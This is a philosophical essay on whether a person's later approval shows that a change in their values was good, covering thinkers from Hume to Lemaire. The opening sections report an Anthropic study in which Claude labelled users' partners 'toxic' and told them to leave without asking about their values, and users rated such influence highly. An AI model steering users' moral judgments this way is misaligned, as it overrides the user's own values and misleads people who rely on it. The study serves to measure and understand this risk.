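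Sharma and colleagues illustrate a distorted value judgment with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. This person knows the facts and believes the forest matters. While discussing the decision with a chatbot, they come under pressure they do not notice, and end up thinking that economic needs should come first. Sharma and colleagues count this as a distortion if the new judgment is inauthentic to the person's values, meaning the deeper principles that guide the person across many situations. The standard is procedural, so the opposite shift, from favouring the economy to favouring the forest, could also be a distortion.

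The researchers could not observe anyone's deeper principles in a transcript, so they measured the *potential* for distortion by how far a user handed moral judgment over to the chatbot. They rated it mild if the user occasionally asked for its opinion, moderate if the user regularly asked it to settle questions such as whether they were a good person, and severe if the user claimed to trust only its ethical guidance. In one common pattern, users asked over dozens of messages whether a partner was manipulative. Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave, without asking what the user valued in a relationship.

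Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 2,100 conversations were severe cases, about 1 in 210 were moderate and about 1 in 70 were mild. Another copy of Claude classified the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, including "none", so the two could still have disagreed often about which cases were serious.

To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 with thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential distortion was of beliefs, value judgments or actions.

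The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user saying they had sent a message Claude wrote and that "it wasn't me". In conversations with signs of distorted value judgments or actions, the share of thumbs up was well below average. Anthropic describes a reversal in which users like the conversations at the time but rate them poorly once they seem to have acted on them.

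The ratings do not show that people generally come to regret bad influences. Sharma and colleagues point out that the signs they used for value judgments and actions often included expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to give it a thumbs down. Suppose one user adopts Claude's view of her marriage, leaves her husband and later writes that she should have trusted herself. Another does the same and is delighted. The method can detect the first user's change of values but would probably miss the second's, even if Claude had influenced both women in the same way. In the December sample the researchers found no cases in which a distortion of value judgments had clearly happened, but they warn against concluding that there were none.

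The researchers did not need signs of regret to identify false beliefs. They looked for users who had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, and then acted on it, for example by confronting the supposed conspirators or ending a relationship. These users continued to rate their conversations better than average, and most still held the belief. They are the study's clearest cases of people approving of an influence that had harmed them. But to find them, the researchers had to rely on their own judgment that the beliefs were false, and they had no equally uncontroversial standard for judging values.

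Users chose whether to give these ratings, and each rating covered a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Some may have wanted someone else to decide for them and been pleased when Claude did. A thumbs up can also mean only that the user found the conversation pleasant or useful, not that they approved of a change in themselves.

Developers have often used ratings like these to train chatbots, by building a *preference model* that predicts which replies people will prefer and rewarding the chatbot for producing them. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgment, and generated 32 replies to each. Users had seemed to prefer replies that did this, but selecting the replies the preference model scored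 highest made them little more or less common.

### A change of mind or an unsteady answer

Researchers could avoid relying on regret by following people over time and watching their values change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this for up to two weeks. They asked people to decide which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how much they drank before their diagnosis. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The researchers analysed the 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions and passed the attention checks.

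When shown the same pair repeatedly, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when the choice was difficult. Participants who considered more features were also less consistent, and those who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent, so carelessness alone does not explain the inconsistency.

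The researchers measured consistency as the share of times a participant gave their most common answer to a pair. Suppose two participants see the same pair ten times, twice in each of five sessions, and both choose Patient A eight times. The first chooses A throughout the first four sessions and B both times in the last. The other chooses B once in the second session and once in the fourth. Both score 0.8, although the first may have changed her mind and the other probably did not.

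To detect changes like the first participant's, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. The predictions matched slightly less closely as the time between sessions increased. In the 153 participants who were unstable on both measures, the importance of the features shifted considerably from session to session. Models trained on these participants' own answers predicted their choices less accurately, with an error rate up to 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 who were stable on both measures.

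Many of the more consistent participants gradually relied on fewer features. They may have worked out what they thought mattered most, in which case their later answers express their values better. But they may just have grown tired of comparing eight features sixty times a session and fallen back on one or two, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even repeated ones, do not show which happened.

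Nobody was trying to influence these participants, and they had no stake in the imaginary patients. With the convert, researchers would also have to separate the effects of the retreat from changes that would have happened anyway. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. That could help with someone who remembers why she changed her mind. But a participant who had become tired might also say she now realises children matter most, and the choice-blindness experiments give us reason to expect she would believe it.

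## What approval after the change can show

To identify people who approve of bad influences, psychologists have to use some standard of their own for which influences were bad. A critic can ask where that standard came from and why anyone should trust it. The best argument for self-endorsement starts from the fact that people eventually have to judge their values by values they already hold, because they have nothing else to judge them by.

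Francis Hutcheson, an eighteenth-century philosopher, believed that people perceive good and evil through a moral sense. He imagined an opponent objecting that we also judge moral senses. We are glad to have one that approves of kindness, and would be appalled by one that approved of malice. That judgment seems trivial if it comes from the sense that approves of kindness. Hutcheson answered that we can assess the moral sense by its own standards, by benevolence or by self-interest. But if we set aside every standard of good and bad at once, we can no longer ask whether anything is good.

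David Hume treated self-approval as a strength. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (3.3.6), he traces moral feelings to sympathy and claims that the moral sense gains force when we use it to judge its own source and find "nothing but what is great and good in its rise and origin". By contrast, he had found earlier in the book that the more he reasoned about whether reasoning leads to the truth, the less confident he became in its results.

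Christine Korsgaard finds a general test in these passages. A faculty, such as the moral sense or the understanding, has authority if using it to assess its own workings gives a favourable result. On her reading of Hume, the moral sense passes and the understanding fails. She adds that morality must also be acceptable from the standpoint of self-interest, and Hume argues that it can be, because kind and honest people tend to be happier. If every standpoint from which people could criticise morality supports it, including morality's own, they have no reason to reject it. Korsgaard's own theory is closer to Kant's, but she defends Hume's method against those who think it too weak.

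This test is harder to pass than one based only on whether people are glad they changed, because they must also look at how the change came about. The fox who believes the grapes are sour would fail it, but the convert passes because he knows about the sleepless nights and thinks they were good for him. He will not object on grounds of self-interest either, because the leaders have taught him that his deepest interest is salvation.

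Hume could rely on the agreement between morality and self-interest because the two might have conflicted and, as far as he knew, nobody had arranged for them to agree. In the convert's case the leaders shaped both, so their agreement is much weaker support. A corrupt faculty can also pass the narrower test. If a cruel god gave people a moral sense that made them admire cruelty, they would admire its origin when they learned of it. Korsgaard recalls an old joke with the same circularity, in which a child is glad he doesn't like spinach because, if he liked it, he would eat it, and he hates it.

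### Methods that recommend themselves

The same problem arises for methods of forming beliefs. An *inductive method* is a rule for how strongly to believe something on given evidence. Since a method's accuracy is a matter of fact, people can use the method to estimate its own accuracy and that of its rivals. Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, calls a method *immodest* if people using it this way would estimate it to be at least as accurate as any rival. He compares this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, since readers would need to know which magazine to trust before they could rely on its ranking.

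Immodesty is a weak recommendation. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes".

A stranger example is *counter-induction*, the rule of expecting the future to be unlike the past. A gambler who follows it and keeps losing can argue that the rule has always failed before, so by the rule it should work next time. Each loss makes him more confident. A closed group can similarly teach its members to treat each objection from a convert's family as further proof that outsiders fear the truth.

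Failing the test is more serious, because if a magazine rates a competitor above itself, readers who trust it should read the competitor instead. Lewis therefore thinks immodesty is necessary but not sufficient for an acceptable method. In a later note, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, he again describes immodesty as a condition of stable trust.

He also found that a test like this can select the wrong candidate. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described a family of inductive methods that differ only in how cautious they are. Suppose a bag holds red and blue marbles. Each method adds λ imaginary marbles to the ones actually drawn, half of each colour. After *n* draws, *r* of them red, the probability that another marble is red is

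(*r* + λ/2) / (*n* + λ).

Lewis proved that, under one of Carnap's ways of measuring accuracy, exactly one method in the λ family is immodest on any given sample, meaning that it recommends itself. If every marble in the sample is the same colour, that method is the one with λ = 0. After a single red marble, it gives a probability of 1 that the next will be red, whereas a method with λ = 2 gives 2/3.

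Lewis kept the requirement and suggested that the family might be too small or the measure of accuracy wrong. Choosing among sets of values by whether someone who held them would approve of them carries a similar risk, because the only set that passes might be fanatical.

### What approval is worth as evidence

Approval can still be evidence that a change was good, but the more often people also approve of bad changes, the weaker that evidence is. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

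In a group of 200 people whose values have changed, 100 for the better and 100 for the worse, the probability that a randomly chosen person changed for the better is 0.5. Suppose that 95 of the 100 people who changed for the better approve of the change. If only 20 of the other 100 approve, then 115 people approve in all, and the probability that an approving person changed for the better is 95/115, or about 0.83. But if 90 of the other 100 approve, the probability is 95/185, or about 0.51, so we learn almost nothing from a person's approval.

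In general, where *G* means that the change was good, *B* that it was bad and *A* that the person approves, Bayes' theorem gives

P(*G* | *A*) = P(*A* | *G*) P(*G*) / [P(*A* | *G*) P(*G*) + P(*A* | *B*) P(*B*)].

The table keeps the prior probability at 0.5 and the approval rate for good changes at 95%.

| Approval rate for bad changes | Probability the change was good, if the person approves | Probability the change was good, if the person disapproves |
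|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.83 |

In the second row, approval raises the probability by about 0.01 and disapproval lowers it by about 0.17. Approval has little effect because almost everyone approves. Only 15 of the 200 people disapprove, and 10 of those changed for the worse. As with Lewis's magazines, failing the test is stronger evidence than passing it.

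In the last row, bad changes almost never leave anyone able to complain, so a complaint, oddly, counts in favour of the change. If a clinic's former patients sometimes write angry letters and nobody who has been on the retreat ever does, the letters may count slightly in the clinic's favour.

Asking more people can help, within limits. Suppose a visitor wants to know whether the retreat generally changes people for the better, and the approval rates are those in the second row. She interviews 100 members and all of them approve. If they formed their opinions separately, this is strong evidence that the retreat is good. She should have expected about five complaints if it was good and about ten if it was bad, and hearing none is about 220 times more likely if it was good. But if members who become unhappy leave, or the leaders expel them, she would hear no complaints either way, so she needs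 to find the people who left.

The visitor also needs to know how often people approve of bad changes they have undergone, and she cannot learn this from approval itself. Someone has to identify bad changes by another standard and then count how many of the people affected approve. The researchers who studied Claude's user ratings could do something like this for false beliefs but not for values. Without such a count, the visitor does not know which row of the table applies to her.

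### Gratitude as permission

Some writers on *paternalism* (coercing people for their own good) have held that later approval can make the coercion permissible, as well as being evidence. Carter (1976), in *Justifying Paternalism*, bases the justification on the subject's actual consent, given before or after the interference. She then builds a more complex condition on this, which she claims is necessary and sufficient. Gerald Dworkin's "wager" on a child's eventual agreement is an earlier version of the idea, which he called future-oriented consent.

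Later consent is not available when people have to decide whether to intervene. Parents who make a child practise the piano can only predict that she will thank them. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers people who stop someone from crossing an unsafe bridge, after which she condemns them for it. It argues that they were still justified, provided they did not know she would object, but that they would not be justified in stopping her again.

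But if a reasonable prediction of consent is enough, the convert's leaders can easily meet the standard, because they have run many retreats and nearly everyone thanks them in the end. More thorough methods make the prediction safer. Parents are usually less sure, because many children grow up still resenting their piano lessons.

In section 39 of *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls objects to this way of justifying coercion with a case about two people of sound mind who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs. Against their wishes, someone subjects both to a psychological process that converts each to the other's view, and in time each sincerely accepts the new belief. Rawls thinks this would still be wrong. For him, paternalism is justified only if the subject's reason or will has evidently failed and the intervention is guided by the subject's settled aims, or by goods that anyone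 would want.

Suppose a Catholic is converted to Calvinism, a Calvinist is converted to Catholicism, and both later approve. If later approval justified conversion, both conversions would be justified, and either would have been wrong only if it had failed. Whoever converted them could then convert them both back, and they would approve of that too. Someone who thinks that approval makes a change good for the person who approves could accept all this without contradiction, since what is good for one convert need not be good for the other. But this view would give people no protection against anyone who could change them and make them grateful for it.

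If the two creeds contradict each other, at most one of the conversions can have moved someone from error to truth. But the process produces sincere believers equally well in both directions, so a convert's approval does not change the probability that their conversion did so, as in the third row of the table.

The natural rule of disregarding any approval that the intervention itself produced seems to exclude too much. It excludes the approval of Rawls's converts and Mele's Beth, but also that of the recovering addict, who would not be grateful if she had never gone to the clinic. It would also exclude most people's approval of their piano lessons, since few come to love the piano without them.

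Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, thinks Rawls rejects later approval too quickly. In her version of his example, a psychiatrist gives a patient shock therapy that changes a philosophical belief. If the treatment simply implants the patient's approval, the psychiatrist cannot cite that approval in his defence, because he could explain it only by saying that he gave the treatment. But the patient might instead develop new values over time and approve of the treatment because of them. The patient could then give reasons for approving that do not mention the treatment. Howard points out that all our values have causes.

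This helps the pianist, who can say what she hears in a Schubert sonata, but it doesn't clearly exclude the convert. He has had a year to develop his new values, and he can give reasons for them that don't mention the retreat, though he learned most of those reasons from its leaders. In the choice-blindness experiments, people promptly defended answers they had never given, so the ability to produce reasons looks like a weak safeguard. The reasons would have to be good, or the person would need to have reached them in a way the leaders did not control.

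### Glad either way

Harman explains why the inference from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it" usually works. When she predicts that she will be glad she spent the evening on her paper, she will be glad because working on it is the better option, which is also why she should do it. Her gladness is a sign that working is better, but does not make it better. She calls the prediction a *defeasible* reason, one that other facts can cancel.

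A principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires seems to support the inference. Roughly, if you reasonably believe that you will later prefer something, that this preference will be reasonable, and that you will not be in a worse position to judge, you should prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs has some appeal, because a belief is meant to be true, and the truth about a given matter does not change while you wait. Harman argues that preferences are different, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love.

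Her central case is a couple deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, which would let the child hear. If they decide against it, they will come to love the person the child becomes, whose character will be partly shaped by deafness, and they can then reasonably be glad of their choice. But they do not love that person yet, so they cannot cite that love as a reason for the choice.

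A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby is in a similar position. If she has one, she will love the child and reasonably be glad that the child exists, even if she can see that her life would have gone much better had she waited. But at fourteen she does not yet love the child, so she has no such reason to prefer having the baby now, and the decision would be a mistake even though she would later be glad of it.

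If she waits until her twenties, she will have a different child and be glad of that instead. Harman holds that waiting is clearly better, so she can choose wrongly even though she would be glad either way. Choosing whichever option would make a person gladder does not work either. Mary, another of Harman's examples, has four children and is just managing to balance her work and family. A fifth child would leave all of them considerably worse off, but she would be more intensely glad of having it than of a prudent decision not to, because love is a stronger feeling than relief.

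Harman lists several facts that cancel the inference. The later gladness might be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It might also come from attachment to a particular person, or from an inability to identify with who one would otherwise have become. The last explanation fits the convert, who sees the man he was before the retreat as a stranger. It may also fit the addict, who feels much the same about her former self. If so, we should stop relying on either person's gratitude, but we still have no reason to think that either change was bad. The case for the clinic would have to rest on her health, her children and the likelihood that she would otherwise have died.

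Harman also considers a simpler diagnosis from the philosopher Caspar Hare, who urged on her that nobody can justify an action by citing a fact that depends on doing it. This would explain what is wrong with the fourteen-year-old's reasoning. But there may be actions that a person ought to take even though she would reasonably wish them undone if she took them and be glad to have avoided them if she didn't. Her preference for avoiding such an action would not depend on whether she took it, yet it would still mislead her about what to do. Harman leaves open whether such cases exist.

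Howard thinks the usual reasoning goes wrong by considering only one option. She tells a story, supposedly true, about an old clown from the Fratellini family who said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. The son is grateful, but his father greatly narrowed what he could do with his life, so he may be grateful only because he has adapted to what was left. If the father had spared his legs, the son would have been glad of that too, and nobody would have had reason to suspect adaptation. Comparing the two options, she concludes that the father should have left his son's legs alone.

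The clown would have regretted neither choice, so the question in his case is which gladness his father could trust. Howard proposes that later attitudes can also justify an action if the person will reasonably be glad we did it and would reasonably have regretted it if we had not. A boy's attitudes give his parents no guidance if he would wish he were at home whenever he was at school, and at school whenever he was at home. A deaf child's attitudes also give no guidance if the child would be equally glad to have a cochlear implant or to have grown up without one. Howard says the parents have to decide on other grounds in such cases. She and Harman disagree about what those grounds would support in the deaf child's case, because Harman thinks it is worse to be deaf and Howard does not.

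Rawls's two converts would be glad of whichever belief they ended up with, so the comparison does not justify either conversion. The convert who went on the retreat, for example, would probably have been glad to stay away. The addict may be different, because many people who are still using heroin wish that someone had stopped them. If she would have been one of them, the comparison favours the clinic. If she would have been happy to keep using it, the comparison favours the clinic only if we have more reason to distrust that happiness than her later gratitude.

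Comparing how people feel after changing with how they feel after refusing is better than asking only those who changed, because a manipulator usually does not control what happens to those who refuse. But in a village that a sect controls completely, neighbours might shame anyone who has not been initiated. Young people who went through initiation would be glad they did, and those who refused would come to regret it bitterly. The comparison would then favour initiation, unless we could show that the sect had made one of these attitudes unreasonable.

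### People who know both lives

We can also ask whether people who have experienced two ways of life consistently prefer one of them. If people are glad after moving from the first to the second and sorry after moving back, they seem to have learned something.

John Stuart Mill's competent judges are the classic example of an appeal to people who have experienced both alternatives. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill allows that people sometimes abandon higher pleasures for lower ones, but he thinks most of them have first lost the capacity for the higher. He doubts that anyone who remained equally able to enjoy both has ever knowingly and calmly chosen the lower.

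A man who takes up heroin has lived both with and without it, and may prefer living with it. Mill could answer that the drug has dulled his enjoyment of everything else, so he can no longer judge both lives. A recovered addict is a better judge because she can enjoy an afternoon with her children and could probably still enjoy heroin, which is why relapse is a danger. Her choice of the afternoon is good evidence in its favour.

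The convert looks more like the man on heroin. He remembers evenings with his old friends but can no longer enjoy their company, because he thinks they are living in error. He could reply that his friends have never felt what he feels at prayer, so they are not competent judges either. The best witnesses would be people who had believed as deeply as he does and then left. But they might disagree, and Mill accepts the majority view when competent judges disagree, which would favor a sect that kept nine out of ten recruits.

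Mill's extra condition also depends on some idea of which interests are worth keeping, because we need one to decide whether someone has lost a capacity or just outgrown an interest. A man who no longer enjoys pulling the wings off flies has lost the ability to appreciate something, but nobody would disqualify him as a judge of cruelty.

Nussbaum similarly observes that people who have gained one of the capabilities on her list do not want to go back. We would expect this after any self-ratifying change. But a capability is an opportunity, and gaining it usually leaves the old way of life open. A woman who wins the right to own land can still leave all of it in her husband's name. If she could easily live as she did before and chooses not to, her choice counts for more than the approval of someone who has no other way to live.

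A closed sect fails this version of the test if it takes away its members' means of leaving, because the fact that none of them goes back then shows only that they can't. Even if the leaders let them leave, members might stay because everyone they know is inside. Addiction usually fails as well, since many addicts would like to go back to the time before they started, even if they keep using the drug. Frankfurt's willing addict is happy with his craving and has no wish to go back, so he passes on that point. One could object that he has gained no capability, because the drug has reduced what he is able to do. That seems right, but it is a judgment about what the change did to him and doesn't depend on his own wishes.

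The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks practical reasoning usually compares two positions, without trying to prove either from first principles. Moving from one to the other is a gain if it clears up a confusion or takes account of something the person had been ignoring. In his example, Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can do both. Once he sees that love and resentment are compatible, he no longer doubts that he loves her, and he trusts his new view because he knows what was wrong with the old one.

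Such moves work in only one direction. Joe can now explain why he used to be unsure, but his earlier confusion gives him no way to explain his present confidence as a mistake. Explaining a change this way is more demanding than approving of it, because Joe has to identify an error. Many self-ratifying changes would fail this test. The fox whose appetite has faded has corrected no error, and neither has someone who takes a pill and finds that he no longer cares about his wife. The willing addict may have no criticism of his old life except that it lacked heroin.

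The recovering addict can explain her earlier refusal of treatment better than her earlier self could explain her recovery. She can say that withdrawal frightened her and that the next dose was always the most urgent thing. Her earlier self could say that the clinic had brainwashed her, but that would not account for much of what she now says about her children or her health.

Closed sects often give their members the kind of explanation Taylor wants. The convert says that he resisted the leaders out of pride, and that what he took for independence was fear of submitting to the truth. He can explain why he twice tried to leave and why his friends still disagree with him. If a member leaves, the leaders can blame that on pride too. But former members say the group wore people down until they would agree to anything, so each side can explain why the other is mistaken.

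The former members' explanation is better than the leaders'. Before the retreat, the convert knew that people reason badly when they are exhausted and alone, so he could have recognised the former members' account as a reason for doubt. The leaders' account would have meant little to him until he had accepted the doctrine. An investigator could also test the former members' account without taking a position on the creed, by checking whether the same methods produce the same results in groups with quite different creeds.

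Requiring that everyone's earlier self be able to accept the explanation would be too strict. The malnourished women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh may not have had the idea of malnutrition before the government programme taught it to them. But a doctor could have weighed and examined them beforehand and found that they were malnourished, whereas the convert's leaders have no comparable way to show that he was proud.

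## Whether full information removes corrupted values

A doctor might have ended the contentment of the women in Andhra Pradesh just by telling them the facts. Full-information theorists hope that facts can correct people's values in a similar way. If corrupted values always depended on ignorance, vivid information would remove them, and nobody would have to decide in advance which values were corrupt.

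### Treatment and advice

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive, or emerge from, *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which the person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. Murphy (1999) quotes Brandt's definition of an irrational desire as one that "cannot survive compatibly with clear and repeated judgments about established facts". Brandt wanted the process to be free of values, with only the facts changing the desire, so nobody may praise the person, offer rewards or use evaluative language.

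For example, a man who grew up hungry may still hoard money in a comfortable old age. If he keeps reminding himself how much he has and how little another thousand pounds would add to his life, he may stop wanting more. If the desire does go away, it was irrational by Brandt's definition.

Peter Railton relies on the advice of a fully informed self instead of treatment. On his view, a person's good is what that person "would want himself to want", as Murphy quotes it, if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

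### The Deferential Wife

The philosopher Thomas Hill described a woman, the Deferential Wife, who devotes herself entirely to serving her husband. She wears the clothes he prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. When he wants a better job in another city, she moves, and gives little weight to the friendships she leaves behind. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy, and proud of how well she serves him. She readily agrees that women are as capable as men, but believes that a wife's proper role is to serve her family.

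Information could change some of what she wants. Suppose she lets her husband manage the family's money because she thinks he is good with it, when in fact he has lost most of their savings. In Brandt's therapy, she would picture the bank statements and unpaid bills until she no longer wanted him to manage the money. On Railton's account, her informed self would know about the losses and want her to take over the accounts. Both procedures give the same result here because her wish depended on a false belief.

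Her pride in serving her husband does not depend on any such belief, and she already knows what serving him is like. A therapist could add what she might have earned, how lonely she was after each move, and how her mother praised her for waiting on her brothers. If this last fact is the covert explanation of her pride, in Colburn's sense, learning it might shake her. But she might dwell on all these facts for months and still think that a good wife comes second. Her desire would then be rational by Brandt's definition. The therapist could not tell her that she matters as much as her husband does, because Brandt rules out evaluative language.

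Railton's procedure probably gives the same result. The wife's informed self has her character plus added knowledge. If the informed self keeps the wife's pride, she will want the actual wife to go on wanting to serve, and may even recommend dropping the few interests that still get in the way.

A desire can also outlive the false belief that caused it. Suppose the wife began deferring to men because her church taught her that women have weaker minds. She gave up that belief years ago but now values deference for its own sake. *Desires based on false beliefs* (2010) discusses a man who wanted Joe to suffer because he mistakenly believed Joe had injured him, and who now wants Joe to suffer even if Joe is innocent. The post calls this very strange but argues that a desire theorist apparently has to accept it, and that the desire's origin makes no difference.

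This creates a dilemma for anyone who prefers informed desires to actual ones because actual desires can rest on false beliefs. If the man wanted Joe to suffer only as punishment for the injury, a theory that counts only what people actually want for its own sake can already exclude the wish. If he wants Joe's suffering for its own sake, correcting his belief does not remove the wish.

### Adding equal worth

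Anita Superson argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) that the usual tests fail to exclude what she calls deformed desires, such as women's slavish desires. The tests require full information and the absence of psychosis, and a woman can meet both conditions while wanting to be subservient. Superson proposes adding a requirement inspired by Kant. She argues that someone who appreciates her own equal worth would be irrational to adopt such desires, because of the same features that make them deformed.

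This fits Hill's own diagnosis that the wife does not understand or properly appreciate her moral rights. She can agree that women are as clever as men and still treat her own plans as mattering less than her husband's. If she came to believe that her plans matter as much as his, she would gain a reason to object to the arrangement.

One could reply that the addition makes this a different kind of test. Brandt allowed only facts, and he would not have counted the wife's equal worth among the facts a therapist could give her. A Kantian may answer that recognising one's own worth is part of being rational, so the test still checks only for rationality. But the wife does not recognise her worth, and no amount of ordinary information will make her. The requirement rules out her values because we have decided that a certain view of women is correct. Nussbaum made the same complaint about Harsanyi's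 "true" preferences, although she was happy to defend those values openly.

A critic could also question how much Superson's requirement of equal worth rules out. A nurse who gives up her career to look after a dying friend puts her friend first for years, but she need not think she matters less. A wife might do for her husband only what he would do for her. An observer would see much the same behaviour in these two women as in a wife with slavish desires. Even a wife who never questions her husband may have no slavish desire, and may instead be avoiding his temper or keeping a home for her children. So the requirement may identify what is wrong with a desire once we know what the desire is, but it does not help much in working out which desire someone has.

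### When the information does the damage

Besides changing people's desires too little, information can change them too much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that vivid awareness can alter what people want without giving them any reason to want something different. Someone who vividly pictured what goes on inside the bodies of his fellow diners might lose his taste for eating in company, though he would have learned nothing that counts against it. Gibbard also imagined an honest civil servant who might take a bribe if he dwelt vividly on what the money could buy.

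The civil servant is the more worrying case, because he would probably approve of the change. After months of imagining the villa and the school fees, he takes the bribes, thinks he used to be naive, and would say the exercise improved him. Every fact he considered was true, and his new desire is rational by Brandt's test because awareness of those facts produced it.

David Velleman found a related problem in Brandt's demand for vividness. The same fact can be represented in many ways, which can affect people's desires differently. A therapist could show the Deferential Wife a film of her husband's pleasure as he sits down to the dinner she has cooked, or a pension statement with nothing in her name. Both are accurate, but the film might make her more devoted than ever, while the statement might make her want a job. In either case, she might feel reminded of what matters, and she would say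 that the therapist had chosen the right way to present the facts. Nussbaum's point about the SEWA videos, that we pick the ones that teach what we already value, applies here.

An obvious response is to give the informed self all information in every form, including direct experience of every life she could lead. Sobel recalls that he, Velleman, Rosati and Loeb all doubted that anyone could have such a "perfect forecast". In Sobel's example, a person with many possible first kisses cannot try them all, because after one she can no longer experience the others as someone who has never kissed anyone.

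The order of experiences matters too. Suppose an advisor lives one life as the Deferential Wife and then another as a surgeon. By the end she thinks like a surgeon, remembers her marriage as a waste, and recommends medicine. If she had lived them in the opposite order, she might remember surgery as a series of lonely nights and recommend marriage. Either way, she has had the same two lives and is glad she finished where she did.

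One way around this is to have the advisor forget each life before she starts the next, and to restore all the memories at the end. Sobel considered this in the 1990s, but doubted that someone who suddenly recovered thousands of lives would be fit to judge them. It is also unclear whose outlook she would use. Sobel worried too that an ordinary life might seem so limited to her that she would think the person she was advising would be better off dead, as some people think about living with severe brain damage.

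Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that the order in which an advisor tries things is not the deepest problem. Choosing peach ice cream over licorice doesn't change a person's tastes, but someone deciding whether to become attentive to other people's feelings or stay stubbornly blind to them is choosing which sensibilities to develop. Each life takes a certain kind of person to fully appreciate it. As Norlin explains the argument, an advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

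To be fully informed about the convert's life, an advisor must feel what he feels at prayer, which she can do only by coming to believe, at least for a time. While she believes, she will recommend the retreat. If she stops believing in order to consider the alternatives, the convert will say that she has lost the experience she needed. Whoever decides whether she ends up believing therefore also decides what she will advise.

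Rosati also argues that a person may not care what her advisor wants for her. For example, a woman might freely point out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs to feel for the friends to understand how much this hurts them, and will then want the woman to be gentler. The actual woman lacks that sympathy, and may be no more moved than someone who hates chocolate would be to hear that a chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order the cake. Most of us would side with the advisor because we think sympathy is an improvement. The advisor agrees, but she judges with the sympathy that the idealization gave her.

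Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of full-information theories to two intuitions: roughly, that a person's good should be something that can move her, and that she can be too ignorant to see what it is. He argues that no single theory can do justice to both. In the wife's case, the advisor may acquire new concerns as she learns more. A well-travelled advisor might be glad to have outgrown her interest in her husband's dinner. Her gladness would show that she now cares about other things, but it would not explain why the wife should care about them.

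Norlin doubts that any of this is fatal. He thinks Rosati shows that an ideal advisor is very hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He considers it an empirical question whether people would care about their advisors' wishes. He also notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories on which the advisor knows everything about her options. We could ask instead what a person would want if she knew all she was capable of knowing. Rosati herself mentions "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

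Beaulieu (1997) defends full-information accounts differently, by counting a person's ideals among her motives. The tactless woman may already wish she were kinder, which would give her a reason of her own to listen to a kinder advisor.

These repairs make the advisor less alien, but they also bring her closer to the circumstances that shaped the person's values. The contented woman who left school at nine might know everything her village can teach her and still know very little about what schooling could offer. The Deferential Wife's own ideal is to be a more devoted wife. A modest idealization is likely to preserve the effects of adaptation on both women. A more ambitious one could remove those effects, but only by turning the women into people whose approval we would also have to examine.

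### Doing without the informed self

Some subjectivists conclude that we should stop idealizing. Heathwood (2005), in *The problem of defective desires*, defends the theory that satisfying people's actual desires is what benefits them. He argues that the desires critics call defective, including ill-informed, artificially aroused and pointless ones, are either not really defective or defective in a way the theory can allow. A desire may be bad because satisfying it keeps a person from getting things she wants more. Or it may be a fault in her character or an affront to her dignity, without making her worse off. On this view, the wife's pride could be beneath her dignity, and satisfying it could still be good for her.

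Stéphane Lemaire counts adaptive preferences as evidence against idealizing, which is nearly the reverse of Superson's conclusion. Many philosophers idealize because oppressed people adapt their attitudes, and it seems wrong to measure their well-being by what they have learned to accept. In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020), Lemaire argues that it is a mistake to use ideal conditions, whether of autonomy or anything else, to erase or replace those attitudes. He also argues that the most natural kind of subjectivism, without any idealization, can explain why these people's well-being is not limited to getting what they have adapted to wanting.

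A more ordinary version of the wife shows the attraction of this. She may be proud of her service and also miss the choir she left in the last city, dislike asking for money, and dread being widowed with nothing. She doesn't need an advisor to discover any of these attitudes. Judged by her present attitudes, a life with friends and a pension would be better than the one she has, even if her pride never changes. In an earlier paper, *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being*, Lemaire maintains that subjectivists should avoid implicit paternalism, and that people's actual attitudes are still open to criticism from within.

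Criticism from within works best when adaptation is incomplete. Hill's character has hardly any interests apart from her husband's. The less she wants for herself, the fewer of her attitudes we can cite in favour of something better. The convert, too, no longer minds the loss of his friends. A critic could have appealed to many of his attitudes during his first days at the retreat, when he was arguing and trying to leave, but few of them may remain a year later.

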